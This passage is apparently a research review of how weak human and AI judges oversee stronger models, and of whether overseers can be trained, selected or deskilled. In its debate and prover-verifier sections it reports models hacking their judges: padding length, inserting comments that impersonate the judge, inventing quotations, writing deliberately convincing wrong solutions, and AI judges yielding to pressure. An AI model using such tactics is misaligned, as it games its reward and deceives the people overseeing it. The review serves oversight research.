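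With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about quality. Wu used a reward model trained on this data to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and its picks were no better than random ones. Yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. The scores also correlated more strongly with length than before, so a model in training could easily win reward by adjusting the length of its answers.

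Wu reversed these labels artificially and didn't train a model on the 50 participants' choices, so the size of the problem in real training remains unknown. Replacing people with AI judges would bring a different weakness. Nine of the 15 models Wu tested almost always objected when calmly told they had chosen the other answer, but under explicit pressure to change their answers, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

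### Answering before judging

Zhou nearly eliminated false approvals on maths problems by requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, and to approve only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers that training had produced. When a prompt told it to recompute the solution, without the stricter rule, it accepted 72%, apparently because seeing the answer influenced its calculation. When Zhou used the stricter rule as the training reward, false approvals stayed at zero.

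If the judge works independently, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself:

false-approval rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those problems

In this experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of these problems, because it had room to reason and the model in training did not. The limit was therefore 7%. A person who can do the work could use the same method, which might make them less likely to follow an AI's suggestion. It is little help to a rater who has never heard of fluconazole, because their own answer would be a guess.

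### Training for answers that are easy to check

A developer can also train the model to produce work that a weaker judge can follow. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in what they called a prover-verifier game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the method as repeatedly training a "prover" to write solutions that a small "verifier" model can evaluate.

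The prover has two roles on grade-school maths problems. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier trains on both, so it is repeatedly trained on the most convincing mistakes the prover can make. In the selection example, this would mean retraining the judge each time the convincing answers became more common.

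Kirchner's team tested people who had limited time to check each solution. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The training therefore made honest work easier for people to check, but it also produced a model that was better at deceiving them. The verifier learns from known answers, so developers can train it on maths problems but not on open research questions. Elasky and colleagues add that the method aims for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

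A tidy format does not by itself prevent judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told a maths model to set out its solutions in short numbered steps for an AI judge. The model's accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell faster. Judge hacking was also faster when the judge was shown two solutions and asked for the better one.

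### Training by debate

In a debate, the judge gets help from an AI that benefits from exposing flaws in another AI's answer. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate makes a weak AI judge's verdicts more suitable as a training reward, though they didn't train a model with those verdicts. One AI wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, then defended its answer. In some trials, a critic also agreed or disagreed.

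In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the judge's false approvals by 7 to 10 points without making it reject many more correct answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked answers far less often once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people who follow an AI assistant make a similar mistake. Further rounds of argument gave no benefit beyond the critic's opening statement.

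A reduction of that size would help much more in some cases than in others. Suppose a critic lowers the pass rate of convincing wrong answers in the selection example from 85% to 75%. If the model starts with 20% right answers, 8% of its answers are wrong after five rounds, instead of 13%. If it starts with no right answers, 98% of its answers still end up convincingly wrong, because convincing wrong answers pass far more often than plain mistakes. The critic would have to keep improving as the mistakes became more convincing.

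Training can make debaters more useful to a judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to argue about stories in front of an AI judge. Debaters used more evidence as training went on. Consultants, who had no opponent, used less evidence and repeated the same quotations more often. Even so, the share of the judge's votes they won rose from 36% to 50%.

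#### A critic that learns too

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained the critic together with the model it criticised. The same Gemini model wrote solutions to hard competition maths problems as "Alice" and argued that they were wrong as "Bob". A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed throughout, gave eight verdicts on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The comparison condition had no critic.

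Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. The two extra points matter less than the absence of a decline. On a task without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

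When Alice had no opponent, she used crude tricks, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues suspect that such tricks are easier to learn than mathematics because they work on every question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own skill.

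Bob could hack the judge as well. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words, which also limited how well he could explain a subtle error. They think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. Telling Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

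Kenton and colleagues compare their results with work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier maths problems. Solutions also became more accurate in that study, but the critic learned to attack correct ones in harsh, emotional language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution was right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving, perhaps because better ones were still slightly more likely to be accepted.

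Letting an AI reply to its opponent may help in such cases. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge so that it could barely solve problems itself, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, her accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, though she too used capital letters and accusations.

Convincing the judge of the truth was also harder than recognising it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. Bob learned this only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

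None of these experiments on debate training used human judges. People probably wouldn't be fooled if Alice pretended to be the judge, but longer critiques, invented quotations and a harsh final attack might well persuade them, given how easily rhetoric swayed people's verdicts even when the debaters had no such training. In practice, a developer would probably train the debaters against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts, and the debaters could then exploit both people's mistakes and any new ones the reward model adds.

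## Can people be trained to judge AI work better?

If a model in training learns to exploit its judges' mistakes, the developer needs judges who make fewer of them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should find out whether such judges exist and whether training can produce more of them. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow a good argument may reach answers they could never have found alone, while a judge with a strong prejudice may reward whichever debater plays to it. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell presented this threshold as an intuition and noted that it might vary widely between questions.

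In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed ahead for years. Irving and Askell hoped researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. They particularly wanted to know whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others, because researchers can train judges only on questions with known answers.

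Training can't fix every bad verdict. In one informal trial, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge believed the dishonest one. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In the next trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, which solved the problem without improving anyone's reasoning.

### Practice

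Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking study in several waves with the same pool of raters, so it provides some evidence about the effect of practice. Unassisted raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly in the first wave and 82.7% in the third. Their accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident also rose, from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third.

As the raters improved, the AI's help stopped being useful. Practised raters scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences with no help, about the same as the 73.3% that raters in the second wave had scored with the AI's evidence. Giving the practised raters evidence made no significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. When the researchers combined the AI's verdicts with majority votes on the doubtful sentences, the whole system was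 right 90.3% of the time with unassisted raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with everything shown. A developer who had tested the help only once, before the raters improved, would have kept using it after it had stopped helping or had begun to lower accuracy.

It is less clear that practice caused the improvement. Jain and colleagues compared waves, not the same individuals over time, and better raters may have been more likely to come back. Suppose half of the first-wave raters averaged 67.5% and the other half 82.7%, which gives the overall 75.1%. If none of the weaker half returned, the average would rise to 82.7% without anyone learning anything. If the weaker raters were half as likely to return as the stronger ones, the average would be

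(67.5 + 2 × 82.7) / 3 = 77.6%

This accounts for 2.5 of the 7.6 points, so dropout could easily explain part of the rise, but only extreme dropout could explain all of it.

Raters may also have worked more slowly. They judged 25.2 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13.0 in the third, although three of the four groups in the third wave also had AI output to read. Extra effort doesn't look like the main cause, because offering double pay for accurate work had raised unassisted accuracy on the doubtful sentences by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Having seen some of the sentences before can't explain much either, because someone who rated 42 of the 1,918 sentences in the first wave would, on average, see fewer than one of them again among 28 in the third.

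The raters had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime, so nobody knows how much practice it took. The benefit to a developer who uses majority votes is also uncertain, because the paper says the first-wave majority was right 80.6% of the time in the main text but 84.7% in an appendix. The third-wave majority was right 85.8% of the time, so the gain is either 5.2 or 1.1 percentage points.

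Practice doesn't always help, even with immediate feedback. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people saw the right answer after every question but improved by less than a point. Fact-checkers may learn more from practice, such as which websites to trust and how to phrase a search.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The best evidence that a short course can have lasting effects comes from forecasting. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module of less than an hour in four years of tournaments about world politics. The module taught forecasters to avoid common errors in estimating probabilities, for example by starting from how often similar events have happened before. Trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure error, were 6% to 11% lower than a control group's. Irving and Askell note that such training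 still improved forecasts one to two years later.

The improvement is small, but the training takes very few resources. The improvement also held on questions the trainers hadn't written when they designed the course. However, the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a better score doesn't show which of the two improved.

Forecasters also eventually learn what happened, while an overseer who approves a subtly flawed proof may never learn of the flaw. Calibration training for overseers would therefore need work with known flaws, and the overseers' confidence might be well calibrated only for the kinds of flaws used in training.

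### Learning where the machine fails

People who have only seen an automated system succeed have little reason to check it. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an attempt to change this. In a simulation of industrial process control, 24 participants used an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and some of them saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice. This is encouraging, but looking up more information doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, and operators in such a simulation know which readings would confirm a diagnosis. A rater who knows nothing about warfarin might become more suspicious of an AI's answer about the drug without knowing what to check.

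A general warning that an AI makes mistakes does little, and the fact-checking raters relied on the AI's reasoning despite several such warnings. More specific training tells people which mistakes to expect. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of training in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software searches past cases for groups of similar ones where people trust the AI too much or too little. A language model then writes a rule describing each group, such as road scenes at night, and people study the rules with examples before they start work. The training made people about five percentage points more accurate at spotting traffic lights in road images with an AI's help, but it brought no clear benefit on a question-answering task.

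The tasks could plausibly differ in this way because a vision model may fail in conditions a person can recognise at a glance, such as poor light, while a chatbot's mistakes on general questions may have nothing in common that a short rule could describe. Written rules also failed to help Shi and colleagues decide which safety questions to give to people.

Rules like these are also specific to one model. If its successor handles night scenes well but fails in snow, the old training could make people overrule good advice. The developer would have to collect new examples of failures and retrain its overseers with each release, and it could collect only failures that somebody had already recognised.

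### AI help while people are learning

An AI can also help teach the subject itself. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, where medical trainees learned to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. In the first, 336 trainees attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the workshop included an AI's output, which outlined each nodule, listed features such as its volume and density, and estimated the probability of cancer. The trainees then diagnosed 30 new scans, half of each workshop group with the AI's help and half without it.

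Surgery and laboratory tests had confirmed the malignant nodules, and the benign ones had not changed significantly in three years, so the right answers did not depend on anyone's opinion. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%).

| When trainees had AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 13.6 points |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 10.2 points |
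| With the 30 scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 7.6 points |
| Both times | 81.3% | 88.8% | 6.2 points |

The first two rows show what people learned, because neither group had help when tested on the scans. AI help in the workshop improved trainees' later unaided accuracy by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan in 30. It also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

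Overall accuracy does not show an important change in the kind of mistakes people made. Trainees who had help only with the 30 scans were more accurate overall than those who never had help, because they raised far fewer false alarms. But they caught fewer of the cancers, about 71% compared with about 79%.

#### Did they learn to judge the AI?

Trainees who had AI help in the workshop also made better use of it later. When the AI was right, they rejected its advice 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who had attended the ordinary workshop. When it was wrong, the two groups rejected it about equally often, 65.5% and 66.7% of the time. These rates give the accuracy of both groups:

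AI in the workshop: (25 × 84.5% + 5 × 65.5%) / 30 = 81.3%

ordinary workshop: (25 × 77.2% + 5 × 66.7%) / 30 = 75.5%

So the whole benefit came from trainees accepting correct advice more often. They did not get better at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the skill an overseer needs most.

He and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from a second analysis, which counts the AI as calling a nodule malignant only if it gave at least a 95% probability of cancer. By that standard, the AI was wrong on 13 scans instead of five, and trainees who had seen its output in the workshop disagreed with it more often on those scans (81.2% compared with 70.5%). But this standard treats a 90% probability of cancer as a verdict of "benign", so a trainee who believed that figure and correctly diagnosed cancer would count as having overruled the AI. The result is therefore weak evidence that the workshop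 taught trainees when to overrule the AI.

Even in the best group, individual trainees did slightly worse than the AI alone. Majority votes by three of them did better than the AI, at 88.8%. The researchers calculated these votes from individual verdicts, without any discussion between the trainees, and the size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 30 scans and five AI errors. Learning from the same annotated examples in the workshop may also have led trainees to make slightly more of the same mistakes. Among people who had AI help only in the workshop, a majority of three was right 73.3% of the time, but would have been right 79.7% of the time if their errors had been unrelated. That gap of 6.4 points was larger than the 5.1-point gap among people who never had AI help.

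#### Comparing your own reading with the AI's

In the second experiment, 80 trainees assessed 15 scans with the AI's help and then 15 without it. On the second 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a group that had worked alone throughout. This effect was much larger than that of the workshop in the first experiment. A third group had a workshop in which the AI showed only the nodule and the probability of cancer. They later scored 82.4% on the same 15 scans, so people can learn something from an AI's answers even without its reasons.

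He and colleagues think the trainees learned because the scan remained in view and they had to make their own diagnosis. Each time they disagreed with the AI, they had a reason to look again. But the AI's answers weren't confirmed feedback, because nobody told the trainees when the AI was wrong. This method works if the AI is mostly right. If it had consistently misread one type of nodule, the trainees might have learned to make the same mistake and become more confident in approving it.

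The experiments were also short, and they tested people on scans much like those they had studied. They show that novices can learn scan reading from an AI they can still disagree with, but not that an overseer can learn this way to check work that no person understands.

### Doctors who had studied AI's weaknesses

Many organisations offer more general training, often called AI literacy, which covers what AI systems can do, how to use them and why their output needs checking. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course of this kind, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate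 errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors who received sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time when the recommendations were sound and 76.1% when some were flawed.

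Because only half of the recommendations contained errors, the average understates the harm on those cases. If the doctors did equally well on the three unaltered cases in both groups, their accuracy on the altered ones must have been about

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7%

That is a fall of almost 29 points, though the doctors still got most of the altered cases right. Nobody had to follow the AI's advice or even read it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted it.

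The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction left doctors with a serious weakness, but not that the course failed. All 44 doctors had taken it, so nobody knows whether untrained doctors would have lost 14 points or 30. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. Afterwards, they did not reliably tell when a chatbot's influence on their reasoning was helpful and when it was harmful. To measure what such courses achieve, researchers would have to assign some people to take the course and others not to, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice.

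### Learning from a system that nobody can match

In each of these experiments, somebody knew more than the AI about at least some of the cases. Chess allows a test in which nobody has that advantage. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach some of its knowledge to four grandmasters.

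The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that influenced which line of play it chose. They kept those that another AI could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games. These "concepts" came without names or explanations. The researchers illustrated each one with positions in which AlphaZero's choice of move depended on it. The grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts.

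All four did better on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points. They were all current or former world champions, and the later published version calls the study preliminary (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025). So even the best people in a field may be able to learn from a system that surpasses them.

The evidence is weak because there was no comparison group. Players might have improved simply by getting used to this type of puzzle, or the second set might have been easier for them. Chance is also a serious possibility, since one more correct answer on a set of 16 puzzles raises the score by about six percentage points.

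The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so the scores measure how far the grandmasters came to agree with it. That is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero has a verifiable record of winning. An AI that proposes a strategy for alignment research may have no such record. People trained to think like that system might become more likely to approve its proposals because they had understood something new or because they had absorbed its mistakes, and their test scores would be the same either way.

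Its training also gave AlphaZero no incentive to mislead anyone. Researchers took the concepts from its internal activity rather than from explanations written to persuade people, which is an advantage if an AI might be dishonest. But finding a strong move is a different skill from noticing that a plausible one is bad. Researchers could test the second skill with the same positions by showing players several suggested moves and asking which ones AlphaZero would reject.

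### Choosing judges instead

A developer could also select the best judges instead of training people, and experience is an obvious way to choose them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

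When the AI's suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% to 82% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and the most experienced 45.5%. Choosing the most experienced radiologists over the inexperienced ones would have more than doubled the number of correct ratings when the AI was wrong, but more than half of the ratings would still have been incorrect.

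Testing people directly would be better than relying on experience, but a short test may mostly measure luck. In He and colleagues' first experiment, the trainees' scores within each group had a standard deviation of about eight points, judging from the reported standard errors. Chance would have produced about that much variation on 30 scans even if every trainee in a group had been equally skilled. If a hospital had picked the top scorers as its reviewers, most of their advantage would probably have disappeared on the next test. The trainees had similar backgrounds, so selection might work better in a more varied group. Tetlock's best forecasters stayed ahead over several years, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference in skill.

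Weighting keeps everyone but gives some people more influence. Suppose three judges make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. The best rule gives each judge's vote a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is that judge's accuracy. With natural logarithms, the weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the strong judge always wins. This rule needs a good estimate of each person's accuracy on the kind of question at hand. If the developer overestimates someone on one subject, the same formula gives that person's mistakes more weight than they deserve.

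AISI lists the main versions of this idea as open questions. They include giving less weight to verdicts that a rater is unsure about and to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated, and combining the verdicts of several raters. Irving and Askell also suggested choosing judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time. Researchers could then choose judges without knowing the right answers, but the method could reward people for sharing a popular mistake. Researchers would first have to test it on questions with known answers.

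Selecting the best judges from a pool doesn't help with a flaw in the AI's work that nobody in the pool can recognise. Training could in principle teach everyone to see it. But people who take the same course may also learn the same mistakes, and adding members to a panel then helps less. A developer could train people first, select those who still do well on a second test, and include people trained in different ways.

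### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some overseers to be competent. As Gaube and colleagues note, Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

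Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need. Authority matters because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

Neither article specifies how long training should last, how well overseers must perform or how to test them. The right training depends on the job, and Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the person or the system would alone. An operator who has practised taking control may be no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. An organisation might meet the wording of the law with a general course like the one the 44 doctors took,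 though nobody has shown that such a course makes people reject more bad advice.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Organisations therefore need to check which timetable is in force for their type of system.

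### Does the skill carry over?

Training for overseers is of little use unless it works on cases the trainers did not have. The hospital trainees improved on new scans and the grandmasters on new positions, but the scans showed the same disease as in training and the positions illustrated the same concepts. The fact-checkers improved on the task they had practised. The rules in Mozannar and colleagues' training describe one model's weaknesses, so they are not meant to work for another model.

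Forecasting comes closest to showing a skill that transfers. Tournament questions cover different countries and kinds of event, and an hour-long course of general advice still helped, probably because starting from past frequencies is useful for almost any forecast. But the forecasters' task was always to put a probability on a clearly defined event. Nobody tested whether the course would help them find a gap in a proof or a security hole in a payments system.

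A general course in checking AI work may add little if checking depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. Irving and Askell thought that the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over between subjects even where expertise doesn't. The experiments on debate have not tested this, because none trained judges on one subject and then measured them on another.

Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could train one group to judge debates about law and medicine, leave a second group untrained, and then ask both to judge engineering debates between AIs that neither group had seen before. If individual scores varied by about eight points, as the trainees' did, the study would need roughly 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain. The debates would also have to include wrong arguments that the AIs had learned to make convincing.

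## Does relying on AI weaken the ability to check it?

Overseers who have learned to judge well may not keep the skill if they work with AI every day. They could stop using their own judgement whenever an AI's answer is in front of them, or gradually lose the ability to judge. People who start their careers with AI might never acquire that ability. The difference matters because overseers who have only stopped using their judgement can start again right away, while training a new expert takes years.

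### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work should say so, because the developer can then ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in writing, and the AI they used answered almost all the questions incorrectly.

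In the last experiment, half of the 853 participants automatically saw the AI's answer. Some participants had money at stake, gaining 10 cents for a right answer, losing 10 cents for a wrong one, and getting nothing for declining to answer. The study reports how often people answered correctly and how often they declined, so the remaining responses were wrong.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
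|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI advice, no money at stake | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| AI advice, money at stake | 14% | 79% | 7% |

With no money at stake, AI advice raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. The share of questions people declined to answer fell by 34 points, and the share they got right fell by 20. The researchers didn't measure confidence in this experiment, but in an earlier one, where people had to ask for the advice, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

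Paying for accuracy doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but made no difference to those who didn't. This suggests that people with AI advice could still answer some of the questions themselves but needed a reason to try. Even when paid, though, they were right on only 15% of the questions they answered, and the payment rules made answering worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. On average, they would have been nearly 40 cents better off declining all six questions.

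Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no easy way of knowing that. The three leading models the researchers tried all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to those models had some reason to trust an AI. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

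If the result holds for overseers, a developer would have as many capable people as before but get less from them. Overseers would confidently approve work when they should have said "I can't tell", and the developer wouldn't know which cases to send to a specialist.

### Doctors before and after an AI tool

The main evidence that professionals lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it on some days but not others.

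The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

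However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time, and doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could truly lose a skill in three months.

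After the AI arrived, doctors using it had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it beforehand. Heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without the AI, or doctors could have lost skill that the AI partly made up for. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, so they may have had an unusually good few months before the AI arrived. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as "hypothesis-generating".

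A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
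| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was 31% lower odds, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI but did not clearly learn from it, and some performed few examinations in the last phase.

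Both studies could be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish doctors may have formed a habit of waiting for the AI to mark something, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

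In a letter about that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can spend more attention on the rest, such as deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. Overseers need those skills constantly, because their job is to notice when the AI is wrong. If the Polish result is real, an organisation could keep all its experienced reviewers and still have fewer people able to find what the AI misses.

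### Programmers learning a new library

Someone who starts with AI has no earlier skill to fall back on. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment, run through Anthropic, in which 52 programmers had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

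The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper gives as 17%. They were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix more of their own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

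Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their work averaged 24%, the lowest of any group. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the weakest programmers may simply have needed the most help.

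More than half of the participants had at least seven years' programming experience, so the experiment shows how professionals learn a new tool rather than how beginners learn to program. It also lasted only about an hour. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People used AI more when it was cheaper to ask, and those who used it did worse once they no longer had it.

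Other evidence is more encouraging. Hospital trainees read scans better after practising with an AI, and chess grandmasters got better at puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves. In both cases, people had to attempt an answer themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A practice pattern that the paper links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had taken part in elite contests. The strongest programmers may use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

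Nobody knows how common each kind of use is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage data cover many people but don't show what they have learned. It concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### A model of where experts come from

If newcomers do learn less, a shortage of experts might not appear for years. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, models this for a firm with two cohorts, juniors and seniors, by extending an earlier model of a single worker by Caosun and Aral. It works as follows:

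1. **Skill depends on practice without AI.** If a worker has skill S, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and gives a share u of the work to AI, then skill changes each year by 0.2 × [(1 − u) − S]. A person who always hands over 57% of the work drifts towards a skill of 0.43.
2. **Juniors do routine work and seniors do the rest.** Routine work follows written knowledge and made up half of the firm's tasks in 2022. The other half needs judgement, and only someone with a skill of at least 0.9 can do it properly.
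3. **AI helps juniors more.** The firm therefore needs fewer of them at first.
4. **AI gradually takes on more of the seniors' work.** AI companies learn from many firms at once, so this happens whatever any one firm does.
5. **Juniors become seniors only by doing work that AI can't do, without its help.** The rate at which the firm produces new seniors, compared with 2022, is therefore

number of juniors × share of their work done without AI × amount of work AI can't cover

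where the first and last terms are also relative to 2022. In the main scenario for 2035, this comes to about

0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87 = 0.36

so the firm produces new seniors at about a third of the old rate. Most of the fall comes from juniors handing over their work, and much less from the growth in what AI can do.

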